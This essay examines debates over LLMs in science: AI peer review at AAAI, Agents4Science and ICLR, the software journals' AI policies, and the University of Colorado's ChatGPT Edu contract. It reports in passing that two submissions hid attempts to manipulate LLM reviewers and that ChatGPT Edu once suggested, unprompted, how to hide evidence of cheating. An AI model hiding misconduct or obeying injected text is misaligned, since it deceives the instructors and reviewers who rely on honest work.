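In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi, Mathijs de Vaan and colleagues analyzed about 2.1 million preprints, using a detector to estimate when each scientist had started writing with LLMs. More complex prose tended to go with better work in papers written without LLMs, but with worse work in LLM-assisted papers. Editors can therefore no longer use careful writing as a rough sign of careful research.

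The same study contains some of the best evidence in favor of LLMs. Scientists posted more papers after they began using LLMs, and the increase was especially large for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, between 43 and 89 percent depending on the server. Many of them presumably write in English as a second language. More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge, but we would expect this pattern if language had been holding back researchers with results to report.

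Brown's plagiarism argument is weakest when researchers use an LLM only to correct their language. A chemist who writes up an experiment in awkward English and asks an LLM to correct the verbs takes nobody's ideas. But the danger of distortion may be greater, because someone less fluent in English is less likely to notice that the LLM has reversed a comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native speakers for their essay trial, so it can't show how much greater the danger is for less fluent writers.

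### The AAAI pilot

On October 12, 2025, Brown mocked the idea that "we need to accept papers generated by LLMs" based on LLM-generated reviews, calling it "deeply unserious." His post linked to an announcement by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs a large annual conference.

AAAI (2025) announced that it would add an LLM review to the human reviews of each paper and use LLMs to summarize reviewers' discussions. It promised that the LLM would not replace human reviewers, score papers or decide whether to accept them. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) repeats that decisions "rest solely on humans." Neither document proposes accepting papers because LLMs wrote them.

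The organizers seem to have kept these promises. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. AAAI had reason to try this, since submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000.

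The AI reviews could still influence decisions, because senior committee members read them when choosing which papers would go on to the second phase. Authors could respond to reviews only if their paper reached that phase, so those rejected in the first phase could not correct an AI mistake before the decision. Of the committee members who responded to a survey, 13.8 percent agreed that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, while 55.6 percent disagreed.

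Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in finding technical errors. But respondents also found that the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Almost half of the committee members who answered said the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, and only 575 of the responses were from authors rating an AI review.

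Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers into which an LLM had inserted 783 errors. It detected 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for an LLM given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76 percent, and worst on problems with a paper's significance, at 45 percent. They did not measure how many of these errors human reviewers would find. Even so, a system that catches many mistakes for less than a dollar is useful if people check its objections and judge for themselves whether the work matters.

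### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

On November 13, 2025, Brown criticized another conference, Agents4Science, which was held online that October with AI systems as both authors and reviewers. The description he gave in October fits Agents4Science much better than it fits AAAI, although people were also involved in both the writing and the reviewing.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organized to study how well AI performs as an author and reviewer. An AI system had to be the first author of each paper, and humans could be co-authors. Three LLMs reviewed the 253 complete submissions and scored them from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the LLM reviews. The organizers then accepted 48 papers based on both sets of reviews.

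No paper was accepted on AI reviews alone, but 174 were eliminated before a human expert had reviewed them. The LLM scores therefore mattered, and they were not very reliable. For the same papers, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. On the papers that humans also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.7 points and GPT-5's by 0.9. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless," while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only their positive results.

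An automated checker also flagged possibly invented references in more than half of the submissions, and two submissions contained hidden attempts to manipulate the LLM reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues published these failures along with all the papers and reviews. Running an ordinary journal this way would be reckless, but the conference was openly labeled as an experiment, and it produced evidence that Brown can use.

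### Reviews that reviewers did not write

AI reviews are also common at conferences that never asked for them. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, which makes a detector of AI-written text. Pangram checked the roughly 75,000 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and classified 21 percent of them, or nearly 16,000, as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, but Pangram reports few false positives, and an error rate of a few percent would still mean that AI reviews were common.

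To see whether this affects judgments, Abdulhai's team compared 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, with one fully human and one fully AI-generated review for each paper. They state in their abstract that the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but their detailed results show a smaller gap, with averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work, and less likely to discuss whether the paper was clear or relevant.

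Attention to reproducibility is welcome, and a difference of 0.3 points will change the outcome only for papers near the borderline. The greater problem is that ICLR, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, prohibited reviewers from generating their reviews with AI. At AAAI, everyone could see which review was AI-generated, and it supplemented the human reviews, whereas at ICLR it replaced a review that a person had agreed to write, and the authors had to answer it as if that person had read their paper.

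## What Brown argued at software journals and at the University of Colorado

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software, and volunteers review the code along with the paper. In March 2025, after reviewers asked whether the journal had a policy on AI-generated code, *Add note about using AI in "Review criteria"* (jromanowska, 2025) proposed a short addition to its guidelines. The first draft didn't require authors to say whether they had used AI, since editors would find it hard to check. Brown joined the discussion on March 4 and argued that the journal should openly discuss copied code.

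### SuiteSparse and Copilot

His example was SuiteSparse, Tim Davis's library for sparse matrices, which are tables of numbers that are mostly zeros. Simulations like Brown's produce them constantly. If a glaciologist divides a glacier into a million cells, the matrix has a million rows and a million columns, but each cell interacts only with its neighbors, so a row might hold just seven nonzero numbers. Because storing all trillion entries would be impractical, SuiteSparse stores only the nonzero ones. It also provides algorithms for this compact form, in which even transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns) takes some care.

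In 2022, Davis, a professor at Texas A&M University, showed that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduced large chunks of his code. One of his prompts asked for a sparse matrix transpose "in the style of Tim Davis," according to Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer quoted in the discussion of stefanv's *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions*. Brown said the copy lacked the copyright notice and contained only trivial cosmetic changes. SuiteSparse's license, the LGPL, lets anyone use the library but requires them to keep its notices and share changes to it on the same terms. A programmer who accepted Copilot's suggestion could break those terms without knowing they existed.

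Naming the author in a prompt invites copying, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary requests lead to copying. The participant who quoted Butterick suspects that specialized scientific requests are riskier than most, because few people have written code for such tasks. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

Brown pointed out that a human programmer can't excuse copying code by disguising it slightly, which is why companies use clean-room design. One group studies the original program and describes what it does. A second group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. A model trained on SuiteSparse can't serve as the second group, because the original code was in its training data. When Brown wrote, a class-action lawsuit was still under way over whether slight changes excuse copying by a machine.

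He also worried about maintenance. A scientist who installs SuiteSparse receives later bug fixes and knows whom to cite, and its developers can show those citations to a funding agency. None of this happens when a scientist pastes in an unlabeled copy of the code. Brown predicted that such copying would "rack up technical debt," meaning shortcuts that cause extra work later, and deprive good libraries of resources. This is plausible, but he gave no figures for lost users, citations or grants.

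Brown conceded that many people use these products, often in lighter ways, and that JOSS could not enforce a blanket ban. Instead, he wanted the journal to call them "ethically fraught" and "legally questionable." Another participant, sneakers-the-rat, suggested that JOSS say, more mildly, that it had no LLM policy yet but that authors must understand their code, explain where it came from and answer reviewers' questions in good faith. jromanowska revised the note after that suggestion and added it to the guidelines on March 5.

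### What JOSS requires now

Ten months later, in January 2026, Smith described a problem that Brown's comment hadn't raised. JOSS had long expected a program to represent about three months of a developer's time. In *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, Smith wrote that AI tools could now sometimes produce comparable code in three days or even three hours, so the amount of code no longer showed how much scholarly work had gone into it.

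Editors now look for evidence that researchers use a program or credibly will, that its developers thought through the design, and that they worked in the open. A project that began in private needs at least six months of public history before submission. This rule is a reasonable defense against programs generated over a weekend, though it also delays careful scientists who worked in a private repository. The new scope favors software that extends existing projects over software that reinvents them, which could help libraries like SuiteSparse.

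JOSS allows AI for most parts of a submission, including the code, the documentation and the paper. Every paper must state whether its authors used generative AI. If they did, they must name the tools and versions, say where they used them, and confirm that people checked all the output and made the main design decisions. An inaccurate disclosure can lead to rejection without review or a report to the author's institution. Reviewers may use AI for tasks such as checking grammar, but not to judge the work.

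This is stricter than the 2025 draft but much more permissive than Brown's rhetoric. It also leaves his licensing objection largely unanswered. Authors are fully responsible for complying with licenses, but someone who accepts a 40-line routine from an LLM usually has no record of whose code it resembles. A reviewer can use the disclosure to find the routine, but can't see where it came from either.

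### The pyOpenSci policy

pyOpenSci, which reviews scientific packages written in the programming language Python, tried to deal with licensing in more detail. On November 18, 2025, Wasser, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating LLMs in Open Source*, introduced its draft policy. Brown was one of seven authors, and the joint text is milder than his own posts. It says "We are not here to judge anyone who uses or doesn't use LLMs," whereas Brown alone writes of "the plagiarism machine."

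Authors must disclose LLM use in the package's README file, which introduces the software, and at the top of each affected module. They must also describe what they used the tools for and how people reviewed the output. These rules are mainly meant to protect volunteers. An LLM can generate code far faster than anyone can review it, so the person who ran the model has to check the result before asking a volunteer to review it.

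Wasser and colleagues then sort tasks by the risk of infringing a license. Reorganizing existing code, improving tests and writing simple utility functions carry a lower risk, because thousands of programmers write such code in much the same way. Implementing an algorithm, building a workflow for complex data or writing logic specific to one scientific field carries a higher risk, because the model may have only a few sources to draw on. For the higher-risk tasks, they recommend that programmers use an LLM to learn about possible approaches and then write the code themselves.

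Using LLM output can violate even permissive licenses such as MIT and BSD-3, which let people copy, change and sell software but require them to keep the copyright notice. Suppose an LLM reproduces 60 lines from an MIT-licensed package and a scientist puts them in another MIT-licensed package without the original notice. The scientist has broken the first package's license, even though the two licenses are compatible.

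Adding the notice would not be enough if the 60 lines came from a package under the GPL, which requires programs that incorporate its code to carry the same license when distributed. Wasser and colleagues say the scientist would have to delete the code and rewrite it by clean-room methods. Relicensing the whole package under the GPL might also work, though a project whose users rely on the MIT license might not want that.

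The post goes too far in saying, without qualification, that LLM output violates the licenses of the training code. The MIT license requires the notice only in copies or "substantial portions" of the software, and a loop any programmer might write is neither. The argument holds for recognizable copies, which an author can't easily spot.

The paper also proposes a version of clean-room design for LLMs, in which one person reads the model's suggestion and describes the approach, and another writes the code from that description. This should prevent copied wording, but it would still carry over a borrowed method without credit, which could be plagiarism by Brown's definition.

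According to the post, recent research contradicts the belief that LLMs make skilled developers more productive, but this may already be out of date. The best-known such study is a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Two months after the post, JOSS changed its scope because AI could sometimes do three months of coding in days, although Smith gave no measurements for this.

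The disclosure rules don't depend on how much LLMs speed up developers, and other reviewers have found the rules useful. rOpenSci, which reviews packages for the statistical language R, credited pyOpenSci and JOSS when it adopted a similar requirement in 2026. However, rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* rejects a change of scope like the one at JOSS, because package authors often want advice while their software is at an early stage.

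### The ChatGPT Edu contract

At his own university, Brown opposed a decision the administration had already made. On February 11, 2026, the University of Colorado (CU) announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities, on all four campuses. Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) put the cost at $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users, or about $20 per user if everyone signs up. The system office pays for the first year, and the campuses pay for any later years. CU can decide each year whether to renew.

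Officials gave two main reasons for the agreement: equal access and data protection. CU's president, Todd Saliman, said that it gives students who can't afford a subscription the same access as those who can. Stevens wrote in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* that more than 28,000 people at Boulder, including over 3,000 faculty and staff, already had ChatGPT accounts under their university email addresses. With ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI would not train its models on their conversations.

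Brown told Montgomery that the agreement "was all in violation of shared governance," the rule that faculty take part in a university's major decisions. He later said that the chair of the Boulder Faculty Assembly had heard about the partnership only the night before. Stevens acknowledged that CU had not broadly consulted faculty, staff or students before finalizing the contract.

The remaining dispute is whether the rule covers this contract. Brown argues that the university's governing laws make the faculty responsible for teaching and curriculum. Stevens replies that nobody has to use ChatGPT and that instructors still set the rules for their own courses. Her reply would be convincing for an email system, but students can use ChatGPT to do the assignments that instructors set, so faculty had a strong claim to be heard before the university bought it.

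Brown forbids his students to use these products, but told Montgomery, "I have no enforcement mechanism." He had none before the contract either, but Scott Ritner, a political science lecturer who also bans AI in coursework, said a student can now answer that the university provides the tool. Jonathan Lack of the cinema studies department tested ChatGPT Edu and told the assembly in April that it wrote entire assignments without objection and once, unprompted, suggested how to hide the evidence.

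### Whether existing use justifies the purchase

The 28,000 accounts support the case for data protection, since some people were presumably already pasting unpublished work into a public online service. They are weaker evidence that ChatGPT helps anyone learn, because some accounts may be idle and people may use a product out of fear of falling behind others who use it.

Brown has cited an experiment on that kind of pressure. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription that their child could use for schoolwork. The parents considered cases in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers were already using AI. According to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), each increase of ten percentage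 points in other teenagers' use raised the average offer by $1.83. The average offer was about $11, or more than 60 percent, higher in the 80 percent case than in the 20 percent case.

The researchers also told some parents about a field study in which pupils practiced mathematics with GPT-4 and then scored almost 20 percent lower without it than pupils who had practiced on their own. This barely changed what the parents would pay, but support for school-wide rules or bans rose from 44 to 57 percent. A parent can sensibly be willing to pay for the tool and still support a school-wide rule, because refusing it alone seems to put their child at a disadvantage if everyone else's child has it, while a common rule puts all the children in the same position.

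The experiment weakens any argument that widespread use shows benefit. It also suggests that giving every student a free account could increase the pressure on those who would prefer to do without. But the dollar figures don't carry over to CU students, who pay nothing and can decide for themselves, because the subjects were parents of children aged 13 to 18 and would have to pay.

### What faculty pressure changed

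Aaron Gluck, a doctoral student in computer science, wrote a dissent letter with other students and faculty. It had more than 450 signatures in early March and later more than 700, according to GovTech's *CU Boulder Community Raises Concerns Over ChatGPT Edu Deal*. CU then postponed students' access to ChatGPT until at least August 14. Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* reported that the university delayed it at the request of its Faculty Council, while faculty and staff got access on March 31 as planned. During the delay, CU decided that students must complete a training module before getting access.

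CU and OpenAI also amended the contract on March 19. Faith Boninger, an education researcher at Boulder who studies such agreements, said the original allowed OpenAI to own student data and use it commercially once it had removed students' identities. She thinks the new wording permits much the same thing, but less plainly. It treats OpenAI as a "school official" under the federal student records law. That status can let a company see records without the student's consent if the school controls how the company uses them. Boninger doubts that CU has this control because it can't inspect OpenAI's internal policies.

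Brown raised further objections in a statement written with Boninger and Alex Molnar, included in the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026). He said the amended contract claims that CU owns what students create, although students own their work. It also requires CU to indemnify OpenAI, meaning to cover certain legal costs and damages, so the university would have a financial interest in OpenAI's defense if a chatbot harmed a student.

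By August, Brown had taken part in a Faculty Council task force on AI and still considered the privacy terms unclear. Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026) reported his concern that the student privacy agreement might not cover research that faculty and students do together outside a class. He also questioned the claim of equal access, since students with money can still buy more powerful tools. He has a point, but a free basic version still narrows the gap for a student who would otherwise have nothing. He also complained that CU's version lacked API access, which lets researchers call a model from their own programs, but Bucket List Community News (2026) reported that CU expected to add it later in the year.

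The faculty assembly surveyed opinion between April 16 and 30 and received 207 faculty responses. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Responses to Open AI survey* (2026) concludes that faculty were "broadly skeptical," so the largest share on each question was almost certainly the critical answer. On that reading:

| Question | Critical answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Should CU give all undergraduates enhanced AI from any vendor now? | No | 55.1% |
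| Is the agreement a de facto endorsement at odds with faculty rights? | Yes | 67.1% |
| Have you created a CU ChatGPT account, or do you plan to? | No, and no plans to | 65% |
| What is your overall assessment of the partnership? | Not in the university's interests | 47.3% |

These figures can't be generalized to the whole faculty, because respondents chose to take part and opponents had more reason to. The survey opened on the day of a special meeting on the contract, which most speakers criticized. One faculty member, who favored teaching students to use AI critically, asked a colleague to read their statement without naming them, for fear of social and professional consequences. Two business school professors defended AI openly. Joshua Nunziato said it helped him give students better and faster feedback, and Jeremiah Contreras argued that refusing to engage was riskier than the contract.

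### The emissions estimate

Brown also estimated that the contract would add about 50 percent to Boulder's carbon emissions. CU's 100,000 users are about 0.03 percent of the American population, and he put their emissions at 138,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is 53 percent of Boulder's 2019 total of 260,096 tonnes, which included 130,471 tonnes from fuel and purchased electricity and 129,625 tonnes from indirect sources, such as the goods it buys.

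Montgomery describes the 138,000 tonnes as 0.03 percent of all American emissions, which can't be right. The United States emits roughly six billion tonnes a year, and 0.03 percent of that is 1.8 million tonnes, about seven times Boulder's total. The 138,000 tonnes would be 0.03 percent of 460 million tonnes, so Brown may have started from a forecast for AI alone. His colleague Emily Yeh, a geographer, told the assembly that AI companies' data centers could raise American emissions by 9 percent by 2030, an increase close to that 460 million tonnes.

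If so, the estimate assumes that each CU user causes an average American's share of AI emissions, 1.38 tonnes a year, which is about as much as driving 3,450 miles in a typical American car. But that average includes AI that companies use for their own business, which is unrelated to students' chatbot use. The 100,000 users are also spread over four campuses, while the 260,096 tonnes are for Boulder alone, and many of those users would have used AI without the contract. The 53 percent figure is almost certainly much too high as a measure of what the contract adds at Boulder.

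Kenneth Christensen, the chancellor of CU Denver, offered a more reassuring comparison. In CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout*, he says that an active daily user who makes 15 prompts is equivalent to a short car commute. He could mean a commute every day or one commute a year. A three-mile drive emits about 1.2 kilograms, so daily commutes by all 100,000 users would emit nearly 44,000 tonnes a year, about a third of Brown's figure. One commute per user a year would emit 120 tonnes.

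Neither man based his figure on measured use at CU, and Yeh noted that OpenAI doesn't publish its emissions. CU's advice was to "optimize AI prompts" and switch off unneeded AI features, which Brown called "classic greenwashing." CU can't show that the advice saves a meaningful amount of energy without knowing the number of prompts and the energy each one uses.

### The decision on renewal

Students gained access for the fall semester. In late August, CU said working groups would gather feedback while the campuses decided how many licenses to pay for next year. CU Denver has continued to invest in the technology. Gonzales (2026) reported in *CU Denver officials believe a new hub could offer lessons to students* that the university opened an AI Hub on October 7 for lectures and training.

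The first contract year ends in December, and it is still unclear which campuses will renew. The Boulder Faculty Assembly planned another survey for November to inform the decision. Its *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* (2026), which summarizes comments on the April survey, recommends that CU let the contract lapse and spend the money on training faculty and on stronger AI tools for courses whose instructors ask for them. Brown, who doesn't want his students to use these products at all, would presumably support only letting the contract lapse.
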